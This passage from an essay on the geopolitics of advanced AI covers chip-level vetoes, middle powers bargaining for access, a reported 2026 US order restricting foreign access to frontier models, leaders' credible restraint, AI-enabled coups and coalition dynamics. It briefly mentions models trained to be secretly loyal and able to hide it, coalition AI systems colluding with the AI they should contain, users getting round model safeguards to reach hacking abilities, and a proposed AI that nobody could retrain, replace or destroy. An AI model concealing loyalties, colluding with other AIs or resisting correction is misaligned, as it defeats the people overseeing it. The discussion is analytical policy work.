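Aarne and Petrie expect lagging states to threaten a veto, rather than regularly use it, to make the leader slow down or share technology. They compare this to MAIM, with licences in place of sabotage.

The coalition's threat to switch off the leader's chips is weaker if the leader can retaliate. Suppose the leader has 72% of the world's computing power, as the United States does now, the coalition has the other 28%, and each can switch off 80% of the other's chips. If only the coalition does so, the leader is left with 14.4% of the original total, about half of what the coalition has. If the leader does the same, the coalition falls to 5.6% of the original total, and the leader again has 72% of what remains.

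A mutual shutdown therefore leaves each side's share unchanged but slows both sides. This helps the side that depends less on AI, such as a nuclear-armed state that fears AI will make its weapons useless. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could always allow small clusters and some approved models to run, which would protect ordinary services such as hospitals.

The veto also has to take effect quickly. Petrie and colleagues suggest chips might need new firmware every three months. If licences lasted that long, a leader's AI that doubled in ability every month could become eight times as capable between the coalition's refusal and the shutdown. Daily licences would solve this, but a broken connection could then turn off a country's AI. A veto over only the largest new training runs would be less disruptive, though Aarne and Petrie think it would be harder to build.

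### Cheating and outgrowing the scheme

A leader could tamper with its chips, secretly make some without the device, or corrupt the factory that makes the guarantee processors. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors take apart a random sample of perhaps one device in a thousand. This gives a 63% chance of finding at least one compromised device if there are 1,000 of them, but less than a 10% chance if there are 100. A hundred chips are far too few to train a leading model, but a thief might need only one compromised chip to extract a shared model.

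Countries might also suspect one another of building hidden weaknesses into the design. Aarne and Petrie propose putting two guarantee processors in each device, one from each bloc, and locking the chip if the processors disagree. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure.

The world's stock of chips is growing fast, which makes existing chips, which lack the device, less of a problem. If the stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and every new chip has the device, chips without it will make up 40% of the total after one year and 16% after two. But nobody can start adding the device yet. Petrie and colleagues say that several technical problems remain and that early versions may have to compromise on security.

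A leader could outgrow the scheme without cheating. Limits on chips don't stop better methods from getting more out of each chip. A state with its own chip industry could also leave gradually by making chips without the device, although others would have time to react. A veto can't undo what the leader's AI has already discovered, so a leader that has designed a decisive weapon no longer needs a licence.

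In the worst case, a state might secretly find a flaw that suddenly frees all its chips from the rules, then veto the fix by refusing to sign the update. Aarne and Petrie think fear of this could make binding rules unacceptable to important states. They think an agreement that only verifies compliance would probably be more stable, because the other states could drop their own restrictions as soon as they caught one cheating.

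### Trading support for access

Middle powers could bargain for access now, without waiting for new chips. In 2026, Forethought published a plan by Tom Davidson that starts from the fact that the United States needs allies to beat China. In return for their help, they should insist on buying the best AI on the same terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. He doesn't recommend that they build their own frontier models. Instead, he would have them:

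- host secure data centres for American AI companies, in return for guaranteed access;
- invest billions or even trillions in those companies once they sell shares to the public;
- use American AI so widely that cutting them off would cost the companies a great deal;
- support American foreign policy;
- prepare to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if the United States refuses them access.

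Davidson hopes that access alone could keep these countries prosperous, because most of the factories, workers and expertise that AI needs to create value are outside the United States. Also, if AI companies compete on price, they may keep only a small part of the gains.

The United Arab Emirates has already made a deal of this kind. According to Chatham House, the UAE used its capital, energy and geopolitical position to secure a place in the American data-centre network and access to advanced models. Chatham House calls the country a valued partner, "not a vassal state", although it still depends on American technology.

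Countries that simply ally with a superpower are making the Vassal's Wager. According to *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, the wager can succeed only if the superpower develops superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a devastating war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chances of these are 60%, 80% and 80%, which gives about a 38% chance of all three. If there is then a 70% chance that the winner respects its ally's sovereignty, the wager has only about a 27% chance of succeeding. The ally would have no recourse if the winner broke its word.

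Davidson's plan is better than the wager because the allies would demand concessions while they still have something to withhold. But it has a similar weakness, because if their help lets the United States defeat China, they lose the alternative buyer that made their threat believable. They would do better to deliver their support in stages, providing each stage only after receiving access in return. Davidson also suggests kill switches that would let allies destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access, though he expects this to become possible only much later.

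China may also be a poor alternative, because it is behind in both computing power and models. Middle powers have 18% of the world's computing power, far too little to close the 62-percentage-point gap between the United States and China. Their threat depends on chipmaking machines, factories and memory chips, and it lasts only until the United States can replace these.

### How access ended in June 2026

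On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The company couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

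Officials gave Anthropic no specific details of their concern, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites reports that an American company had warned the government that users could get around the models' safeguards and gain unrestricted access to the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

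Two weeks later, the department exempted "trusted partners" from the restrictions on Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored access for a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. DW reported that OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026).

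Customers had little legal warning. Mayer Brown notes that the department had said in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software generally wasn't an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over such access. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority.

The withdrawal lasted less than three weeks, and the government may have had a good reason for it. But it shows that a contract with an American company can't guarantee access if the American government objects. Hosting a data centre wouldn't have helped, because the order covered foreigners everywhere. A model already running on the host country's own locked chips, as Petrie and colleagues propose, would have kept working. Middle powers therefore need promises from both the American government and American companies, and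 preferably a technical arrangement that neither can reverse.

### Why a leader would agree

A state that isn't sure of winning has a reason to settle. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the United States and China should each prefer a guaranteed 20% of power to a 20% chance of having all of it. If, for example, the value of power rises with the square root of a state's share, so that the first few per cent matter most, a state with a probability p of winning everything would accept a guaranteed share of p². At 20% it would settle for 4%, but it would demand 64% at 80% and 90% at 95%, and once it had won it would have no reason to share.

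Fear of catastrophe is another reason to keep an agreement. Aarne and Petrie model two states that can each keep an agreement or restart the race. They find that a 10% risk of catastrophe could be enough to make both keep it if winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power and the first state to break the agreement has a 75% chance of winning. A simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. If the existing balance is worth 1, and losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, breaking the agreement is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 before counting the risk of catastrophe, so a risk above 11% makes it worse than the existing balance.

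That result depends heavily on how much the leader values winning. If it values winning three times as much as the existing balance, the risk has to exceed 56%. A confident leader would therefore rather offer what Aarne and Petrie call a sovereignty guarantee, a promise not to build weapons that threaten other countries' survival. It could then keep its economic and technological lead. The lagging states would have to trust it not to develop an unforeseen weapon, and by then they would be too weak to insist on more.

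### Making the leader's promises believable

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use a decisive strategic advantage to destroy them, so that they don't start a war first out of fear. Such assurances face two main difficulties. A penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made much richer. Intentions can also change, because a new government may be more aggressive or the current one may be tempted once it can dominate.

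They divide the costs that could back a promise into four kinds:

- A government that ties its hands pays only if it breaks the promise, for example by losing its reputation.
- It pays sunk costs immediately, whatever it does later.
- It pays instalment costs in the future, whatever it does.
- It pays reducible costs immediately but recovers them by keeping the promise.

Sunk and instalment costs don't distinguish a restrained government from an aggressive one. An aggressive government would accept them too, because doing so would keep the peace until it is strong enough to dominate. Only a penalty at least as large as the gain from breaking its promise would restrain such a government. A damaged reputation is unlikely to be enough, especially since American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an enemy.

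Patell and Guest think reducible costs are more promising. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked someone, the host could seize or destroy them. Suppose the United States placed a third of its 72% share of computing power abroad. If the host and its allies seized these chips, the United States would lose its majority, with 48% to everyone else's 52%. To take the chips back by force, it would have to attack the host and its original target at the same time. Hosting data centres could therefore give middle powers leverage, provided they could take control of the chips quickly.

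Weapons could also have limits built in. An active shield would fire only after an enemy attacked, and a simpler version would disable a missile that entered a rival's airspace. Another device might automatically cut power to American military data centres if the United States struck first. Either side could try to deceive these systems with false signals. Rivals would also have to be sure that the United States had no weapons without such limits.

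More ordinary measures would reassure other countries less. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into its models' instructions, appoint officials known for restraint, and give Congress more control over first strikes. A law giving Congress that control would need careful wording. A 2014 bill covered combat "involving members of the armed forces" that lasted more than a week, but an AI attack might involve no soldiers and be over in hours.

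Davidson's plan goes furthest. He wants middle powers to demand that superintelligence refuse to help the United States crush them. To make this binding, Americans would have to be unable to retrain the AI, replace it or destroy its data centres, which means permanently handing military and political power to an AI. Outsiders would also find it very hard to verify that the commitment was binding, a task Davidson compares to judging who would win a civil war.

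Partial reassurance may be enough to prevent a war. Suppose a rival would lose 100 if the United States destroyed it and 30 by fighting a war to prevent that. It should fight only if it thinks the chance of destruction is above 30%. Measures that lowered its estimate from 40% to 25% would prevent the war, even though the rival would still be afraid. Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is much more feasible while rivals are unsure whether the United States can gain a decisive advantage or would want to use it. As evidence of such an advantage grows, the same measures will reassure rivals less.

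### Sharing power inside the leading country

Other countries can trust a leader's promises more if no small group can break them alone. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator take power in the United States. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even dictators now need soldiers and officials to obey them, but AI systems loyal to one person could replace both. A company's leaders might also train models to be secretly loyal, or keep the most powerful models for themselves.

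Their main remedy is to give several independent groups access to strong AI, depending on what it can do:

| Ability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Military research and weapons | Few users, with several government bodies overseeing them |
| Hacking and cyber defence | First the people who protect critical systems, with several parties monitoring them |
| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors |
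| Strategy | The public where possible, otherwise board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

Legislators from all major parties would learn what the models can do and how the government uses them. Courts could help oversee any national AI project and might be able to block unlawful orders to large groups of autonomous weapons. The armed forces would buy AI from several suppliers, and no one person could command enough of it to stage a coup.

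Rival companies with similar models could use them to monitor one another's systems and look for secret loyalties. If one project were far ahead, no outsider would understand its methods well enough to check its systems, and its own AI might conceal any secret loyalties. Davidson and his co-authors therefore advise against merging American developers into a single project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. They accept that a single project could be easier to protect from spies and would face less pressure to race.

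However, access to a strong model doesn't guarantee power. A legislature with the best strategic advice would still need computing power, expert staff and armed forces that obey the law. The authors admit that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards while seizing power. They hope that leaders will accept limits now, before anyone knows who would benefit from a coup. Much also depends on the executive. Under the restrictions of June 2026, one government department decided for several days which American organisations could use Mythos 5.

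### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

At their May summit in Beijing, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*) but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). After meeting in Washington in September, they set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both sides. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

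Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

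These agreements could help prevent an accidental war, and Patell and Guest value regular diplomacy as a way to negotiate stronger commitments. But the agreements don't give China access to American models or a veto over American computing power. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent abroad. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

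## Whether coalition members stay together

The talks between Washington and Beijing exclude every other government. Those governments have more influence together than apart, but even a coalition strong enough to restrain the leader can fail to form or later break up, because acting in the group's interest may hurt individual members.

### Why each country is tempted to stay out

Suppose ten countries are considering whether to cut off supplies to the leader. Each country that joins loses 4 units of benefit, mostly in trade, and makes all ten safer by an amount worth 1 unit to each. If all ten join, each gains 10 − 4 = 6. But a country that stays out while the other nine join gains 9. Whatever the others do, a country that joins loses 4 and gets back only 1, so if each government decides separately, none joins and they all miss out on the gain of 6.

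*The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) describes how free-riding applies to alliances. Containing a dominant state benefits everyone it might conquer, so each state would rather leave the work to the others. This is most tempting for distant states. A state that borders the threat has the most to lose and can fight from its own defences, while a distant one has to pay to send its army abroad. With an AI leader, no country is closer to the threat than another, since software can reach them all at once. No government is obviously the next target, so each can wait for another to act.

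A country may also be willing to contribute its share but afraid to go first. If the leader can do damage worth 6 in retaliation, a country that acts alone suffers all of it. Seven countries acting together would lose less than 1 each if the damage were spread equally, but the leader has no reason to spread it and can direct all 6 at one member. The other members may then leave unless they had agreed beforehand to share the loss.

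A dominant power can use rewards as well as threats to break up a coalition. Kaufman and his co-editors note that expanding powers offered individual opponents incentives to stay neutral or change sides, and also bribed officials and exploited factions inside rival states. An AI leader could similarly promise large orders to the maker of a machine it needed, and that company would then lobby its own government against an embargo.

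Members may also disagree about whom to contain. When several states are strong, weakening one can help another dominate. For example, countries that help the United States keep advanced chips from China weaken the second-strongest AI power and extend the strongest one's lead. That makes sense for a government that fears China more, but such a government can't easily join a coalition with one that fears the United States more. The coalition's AI systems could also collude with the AI they are supposed to contain.

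### How often coalitions stopped a dominant state

Scholars developed balance-of-power theory to explain modern Europe, so European history can't show whether the theory holds elsewhere. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) therefore examines eight other state systems that together span more than 2,000 years. They include the Middle East under Assyria, the Greek cities facing Persia, the Mediterranean during Rome's rise, ancient India and China, the Americas before and after Columbus, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

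The researchers asked whether power stayed divided among several states and whether states tried to keep it that way. They counted an action as balancing only if it aimed to stop the state that might dominate the whole system. They counted allying with that state against a local enemy as bandwagoning. They found no general tendency toward balance. In the companion book, Kaufman and colleagues report that the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance".

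Eight cases can't show how often one state achieves dominance, but they are enough to refute the idea that coalitions reliably prevent it. The political scientist Daniel Nexon reviewed four books on the subject in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* and concluded that only a weak version of balance-of-power theory might survive. In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), he explained that this version would have to separate states' efforts to balance from any prediction that they will succeed.

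Europe may have been different partly because new powers kept joining from outside. Russia and later the United States entered European politics and helped defeat states that the older powers might not have stopped alone. An AI coalition can't expect similar help, because every large economy is already involved.

Another factor is how easily a conqueror can use what it takes. Empires with good administrators turned captured land into taxes and soldiers, and each conquest made the next one easier. An AI leader that seized a working data centre might be able to use it within days, unless the owner had locked or destroyed the chips. Making captured researchers cooperate would be much harder.

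MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) gives more hopeful examples. It lists seven alliances between rivals, from the Greek league against Persia in 481 BC to the campaign against the Islamic State. Athens and Sparta were competing to lead Greece when they allied. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. MIRI argues that the United States and China could similarly unite against superintelligence, which threatens both.

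These cases show that hostility between members needn't prevent a coalition. But MIRI chose alliances that formed, so the list can't show how often others failed to form. In several of these cases, the enemy had already attacked. The Soviet Union, for example, joined Britain's side only after Germany invaded it in June 1941. A coalition against an AI leader would have to form while the leader was still selling useful software to the coalition's members. MIRI acknowledges that the danger isn't yet as clear as an invasion, though it expects this to change. It also points out that coalitions last only as long as the threat does, while a halt to AI development might have to last for decades.

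### How Qin divided its opponents

In the fourth century BC, seven major states competed for control of China. By 221 BC one of them, Qin, had conquered the other six. Qi Haixia's *Balancing in Ancient China* lists eight coalitions that formed against Qin.

| Years BC | Members of the coalition | Major states that stayed out | Successful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 318 | Wei, Han, Zhao, Yan, Chu | Qi | No |
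| 298–296 | Qi, Han, Wei | Zhao, Chu, Yan | Yes |
| 294–286 | Han, Wei | Qi, Zhao, Chu, Yan | No |
| 287 | Qi, Han, Zhao, Wei, Yan | Chu | Yes |
| 274 | Qi, Wei | Han, Zhao, Yan, Chu | No |
| 259–257 | Chu, Wei, Zhao | Han, Yan, Qi | Yes |
| 247 | Wei, Chu, Han, Yan, Zhao | Qi | Yes |
| 241 | Chu, Zhao, Wei, Han, Yan | Qi | No |

Qin's opponents won half the time, but the six states never all fought it together. Yan and Chu were listed as members of the coalition of 318 BC but sent no troops. Coalitions that won only set Qin back, and their members then went back to fighting one another. Yan attacked Zhao in 251 BC, soon after Zhao had fought two exhausting wars against Qin. States that had lost land to Qin often tried to make up for it by taking land from a weaker neighbour.

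The state of Qi could have been the centre of a lasting coalition. It was rich, strong and far from Qin, and it had twice led wars that stopped an earlier contender, Wei. But Qi frightened its neighbours by expanding. In 284 BC five states, including Qin, invaded and almost destroyed it. Qi recovered its independence five years later but was much weaker, and it stayed out of the last three coalitions. It remained neutral while Qin conquered the other five states, and then Qin conquered it.

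To split its enemies, Qin made separate alliances with individual states, and later befriended distant states while attacking nearby ones. For a long time it also demanded only pieces of territory from the states it defeated. Qi Haixia argues that contemporaries tolerated this but thought violently annexing a major state broke the accepted rules. The states of Wei and Qi did so early and met determined opposition, while Qin waited to annex major states until nobody could stop it.

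The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but thin. With the three coalitions against Wei and Qi included, coalitions succeeded in four of the five cases where the target had violently annexed a large state, and in three of the six where it hadn't. Domestic reforms had also made Qin very good at war. The political scientist Victoria Hui gives more weight to these reforms and to Qin's skill at dividing its opponents.

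An AI leader could follow a similar course without planning to. It might sign separate access deals with distant countries, pressure its closest competitor, and never take a step that everyone recognised as a bid for dominance. Its rivals might meanwhile spend their effort opposing a more aggressive but weaker power.

### Land powers and sea powers

Coalitions did better in Europe, where great powers often allied against a leading land power but seldom against the leading sea power, even when it was far ahead of the others. Levy and Thompson (2010) found this pattern in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, which compared five centuries of alliances within Europe with those in the wider maritime world. They also found that as power at sea became more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became rarer and smaller, and more states allied with it than against it.

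Levy and Thompson's earlier research, summarised in their paper *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), found that great powers consistently resisted land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not leading land powers that were weaker. Coalitions against a land power therefore tended to form late. Levy and Thompson also warn that these patterns probably don't apply to other international systems.

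A large army can cross a border, occupy a country and replace its government. Levy and Thompson argue that sea powers such as the Netherlands, Britain and the United States usually had smaller armies and wanted markets more than land. They also offered other countries benefits such as safer trade and help against a threatening neighbour. Some states resented the sea powers' economic dominance, but far less than they feared invasion. In 1915, the British writer Norman Angell said the world feared Germany more than Britain because British sea power "does not encroach on social and political freedom".

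The political scientist David Blagden objected that this comparison neglects geography and states' own arms build-ups. Water makes it harder for an island power to invade its neighbours, so they may feel safe whatever its intentions. A state can also resist without allies by arming itself, which a count of alliances would miss. Germany, for example, began building a large battle fleet in 1898 with Britain in mind.

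Levy and Thompson answer the geographical point by arguing that the important difference is between controlling territory and dominating markets, and that a leader in trade doesn't need political control over other great powers. This explains why states might not fear a sea power and why they might welcome one. The objection about arms is harder to answer with a study of alliances. It's easier to tell whom an alliance opposes than whom a larger defence budget is meant to counter, but the budget may matter more.

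China has built its own AI models and chips instead of assembling an alliance against the United States, and Europe has started its own laboratory. Researchers who counted only alliances would miss these efforts and conclude that almost nobody was resisting the American lead.

### Which kind of power an AI leader resembles

In late 2026, the United States mostly resembles a sea power. Its companies sell AI services that other countries want, and governments such as the UAE's have aligned more closely with Washington to get them. If Levy and Thompson's pattern holds, a larger American lead would attract more partners, and serious opposition would come late, if at all.

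A sea power, however, couldn't quickly turn its merchant ships into an army, but AI that designs medicines and writes software for foreign customers may also be able to design weapons or break into military networks. A leader in AI could keep selling useful services until it had the means to threaten other countries' territory. By then, its partners might depend on its AI to run their economies.

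Sea powers also treated weak countries much worse than strong ones. Levy and Thompson's findings concern great powers, whose territory the leading sea power generally left alone. Britain and the Netherlands traded and allied with other European states while conquering large parts of Asia. A middle power that fell far behind in AI might be like an Indian kingdom facing the East India Company rather than a European ally.

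An AI leader would look more like a land power if it used AI to disable another country's defences, built autonomous forces large enough to occupy territory, or cut off access to AI until a government gave up land or changed its laws. It would also look more like one if it stopped selling its best systems, because other countries would lose the benefits of its lead but still face the dangers. The American order of June 2026 showed foreign customers how dependent they were, but it was brief and threatened nobody's territory, so it gave them more reason to find other suppliers than to form a hostile alliance.

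If the leading state lost control of its AI, other governments might want to stop the AI but help the state, as neighbours would after a nuclear accident. A coalition formed for that purpose would be easier for the leader to join than one formed against it, and would do less to limit the leader's power.

### How governments are aligning in 2026

No coalition against the American lead exists. The most prominent new proposal, the Manchester Compact, is an attempt to bring everyone into one agreement, including the leading powers. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced it on 30 November 2026 and hopes to conclude it during Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

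- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute had warned him, though with high uncertainty, that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it.

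A country or company could meet all four aims and still dominate everyone else, because none of them limits how far one may get ahead. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham has presented Britain as an "honest broker", and a broker can't easily organise one side against the other. The compact could still help a later coalition. If independent experts could examine the leading developers, governments would have better evidence of who was ahead and how dangerous their systems were, and so less reason to disagree about the threat.

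The timetable is slow, however. In The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Burnham acknowledges that the world can't wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027, which is a year away. That is longer than the gap between American and Chinese models. Britain plans to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, which could bring the discussion forward.

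Britain also has to win over the G20, which has agreed to much less. In September 2026, ministers from G20 countries met in North Carolina, where the American hosts secured agreement on what they called the Carolina Principles. According to MeriTalk, these favour flexible regulation and existing rules for each sector over new requirements. The G20 statement asks members to develop their own policies and to "preserve national sovereignty" over emerging technologies. Independent checks on American or Chinese developers would be hard to reconcile with that wording if either government objected.

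MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026) reports that China accepted the September statement, in which G20 members promised to cooperate on AI and supply chains, but only partly accepted a separate statement by finance ministers. This shows that governments with conflicting interests can agree to general commitments on AI. It is less clear what they would accept if they had to give something up.

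The United States is organising its partners through Pax Silica, its initiative on AI supply chains. For a coalition trying to contain the United States, this ties Japan, South Korea and the European Union to the wrong side, although they include the suppliers that could put most pressure on it. The draft State Department letter against "duplicative initiatives" would tie them more closely if Washington sent it. Qin's alliances with individual states were similarly meant to keep them from uniting against it. But the American partners have their own reasons to cooperate, including protection against China and access to the best chips.

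Most middle powers don't have to commit fully to one side. Kaufman and his co-editors expect states of medium strength to hedge, cooperating with a potential hegemon while encouraging others to take on the burden of resisting it. The European Union fits this description fairly well, since it belongs to Pax Silica but is also starting its own laboratory. Other countries can buy American services for their most demanding work and keep Chinese open-weight models in reserve.

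Hedging between two powers protects a country against losing one supplier, but it does little to contain either power. It can also quickly become difficult, because a country that builds its public services around one side's chips, cloud and security rules may find it too expensive to switch later, and each government that commits to one side leaves fewer partners for the others.

### Treaty terms that discourage defection

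In the example with ten countries, penalties on outsiders can make joining worthwhile. Suppose each member restricts trade with non-members, which costs each outsider 0.6 per member, and that the cost of 4 includes what members lose from these restrictions. A country that joins m existing members gains 1 in safety and avoids penalties of 0.6m. It should join if 1 + 0.6m is more than 4, which requires at least six existing members. With fewer than five members, every member would do better to leave.

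The first members therefore need protection until enough others join. An entry threshold, like the one in the proposed middle-power agreement, provides it. If the costs begin only when seven countries have signed, an early signatory risks little. Once the seventh signs, each member gains 7 − 4 = 3, and the penalties give the remaining three countries a reason to join as well. However, a threshold also lets the leader stop the whole agreement by persuading one or two countries not to sign.

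The leader can also buy members out afterwards. In a coalition of seven, each member is only 0.6 better off inside than outside, so an offer slightly above that is enough to remove one. The remaining six are no better off inside than outside, so the next leaves for almost nothing, and the rest then have a reason to follow. In a coalition of ten, the leader has to pay four countries 2.4, 1.8, 1.2 and 0.6, a total of 6, before the others start to leave by themselves. This is ten times the amount needed to break up a coalition of seven. A coalition should therefore recruit quickly after it reaches the threshold, since extra members make it both stronger and harder to break up.

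Penalties for leaving have a similar effect. If each country pays a deposit of 1 that it loses when it leaves, the leader must spend 3 instead of 0.6 to break up the group of seven. A deposit works better than a fine because a country that leaves under the leader's protection can refuse to pay a fine. The first version of the middle-power agreement didn't address separate American offers to its members, though one of its drafters has since suggested very heavy penalties for defection.

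| Cause of failure | Treaty term that addresses it | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | Joint penalties on non-members | Too weak while the coalition is small |
| Fear of acting first | Entry threshold | The leader can keep the coalition just below it |
| Punishment of a single member | Shared compensation fund | Rich members have to pay most of it |
| Offers to single members | Deposits and other costs of leaving | May discourage countries from joining |
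| Disagreement about the threat | Joint monitoring and agreed red lines | Needs information that the leader may hide |

The wars against Napoleon provide a good precedent for a compensation fund. Qi Haixia notes that Britain helped finance the states willing to risk fighting France, and that China had no equivalent when Qin was rising. In an AI coalition, the European Union or Japan might have to compensate a smaller supplier for lost customers.

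These terms would be unnecessary if each government expected to gain more than it lost from its own participation. In the example, a country that values its own contribution at 5 instead of 1 joins regardless of what the others do. The drafter who suggested penalties for defection expects governments to be hard to tempt away if they believe superintelligence would end their independence even in the best case. That is probably true of the Netherlands, whose lithography machines the leader can't easily replace. A country that supplies nothing the leader needs could be just as worried and still conclude that its joining would change nothing.

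## Whether parity is safer than a clear lead

A coalition could catch up with the leader and still leave everyone worse off. Developers of similar strength may race one another and neglect safety, and states of similar strength may be more likely to go to war. Parity is worth aiming for only if these dangers are smaller than the danger of letting one actor dominate.

### Why parity might be safer

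An actor that nobody can resist or remove doesn't have to keep its promises. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves so fast that the first project to match human abilities alone decides what happens next for the whole world. The project could share power by publishing its models or handing them to political leaders. It could also use sabotage, persuasion or force to stop anyone else from building superintelligence, and claim the resources of space. People who trust the project's present leaders would also have to trust their successors.

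Under parity, others can correct a mistake. If one of five equally strong countries gives its AI badly chosen goals, the other four can warn it, avoid copying it or defend themselves, whereas nobody can stop a dominant country that makes the same mistake. But this advantage disappears if a single mistake can destroy everyone, because each additional developer then only adds another chance of disaster. People disagree about parity largely because they expect different kinds of mistakes.

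Parity also protects a variety of values. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that humanity is less likely to reflect together and explore many kinds of future if few people hold power. People have often been confidently wrong about morality, and a power that had made the dominant views of 1700 permanent would have preserved slavery.

### Spreading technology and strengthening defence

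Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the blockchain Ethereum, argues for spreading technology on purpose in his essay *Balance of Power* (December 2025). He values what strong governments, companies and popular movements can achieve, but fears all three. In the past, large organisations were clumsy and their knowledge leaked to competitors, which made it hard for any of them to take over. He thinks both limits have weakened. Automation lets a few people run something huge, and a company can sell a product worldwide without letting anyone study or change it. His remedies include:

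- common standards required by law, such as the European Union's rule on USB-C charging ports;
- bans on contracts that stop employees from moving to a competitor;
- copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes an improved version of a program to publish its code;
- a tax on products whose makers keep the technology to themselves, falling to zero for those who share it;
- products that work with a dominant company's service without its permission, such as independent apps for a social network.

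Some of these measures would work better for AI than others. Researchers who are free to change jobs carry methods with them, which helps followers keep up. A tax on secrecy would do little about a model that a company uses only internally, unless the tax also covered internal use. None of these measures gives followers the chips to train the next model.

Spreading technology also spreads the means to do harm. Buterin's answer is defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which he set out in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants people to develop technologies faster if they protect without making it easier to attack, such as air filters and vaccines against pandemics, secure software, and tools that help people judge what is true. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that defensive technology would make the world less like the Mongolian steppes, where people had to conquer or be conquered,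 and more like places where mountains and rivers make conquest harder.

With good defences, small countries would need less help from a coalition. But the technology has to arrive in time. One laboratory could release an engineered virus, while defenders would have to put filters in millions of buildings. Good defences also wouldn't stop a leader from dominating the world economy without attacking anyone.

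### How a race affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes the classic argument against having many developers. In its model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds. When µ is high, capability matters more to winning than willingness to take risks.

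Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. They all choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/µ. But its AI is now more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

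s = µ/(en)

If µ is at least en, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise, the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2 and face a 50% risk, while five teams choose 1/5 and face an 80% risk. The table adds results for lower hostility and for teams that know more, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with µ still at 1.

| Hostility | What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
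|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1 | No team's capability | 50% | 80% |
| e = 1 | Its own capability | 67% | 83% |
| e = 1 | Every team's capability | 67% | 83% |
| e = 0.5 | No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| e = 0.5 | Its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| e = 0.5 | Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

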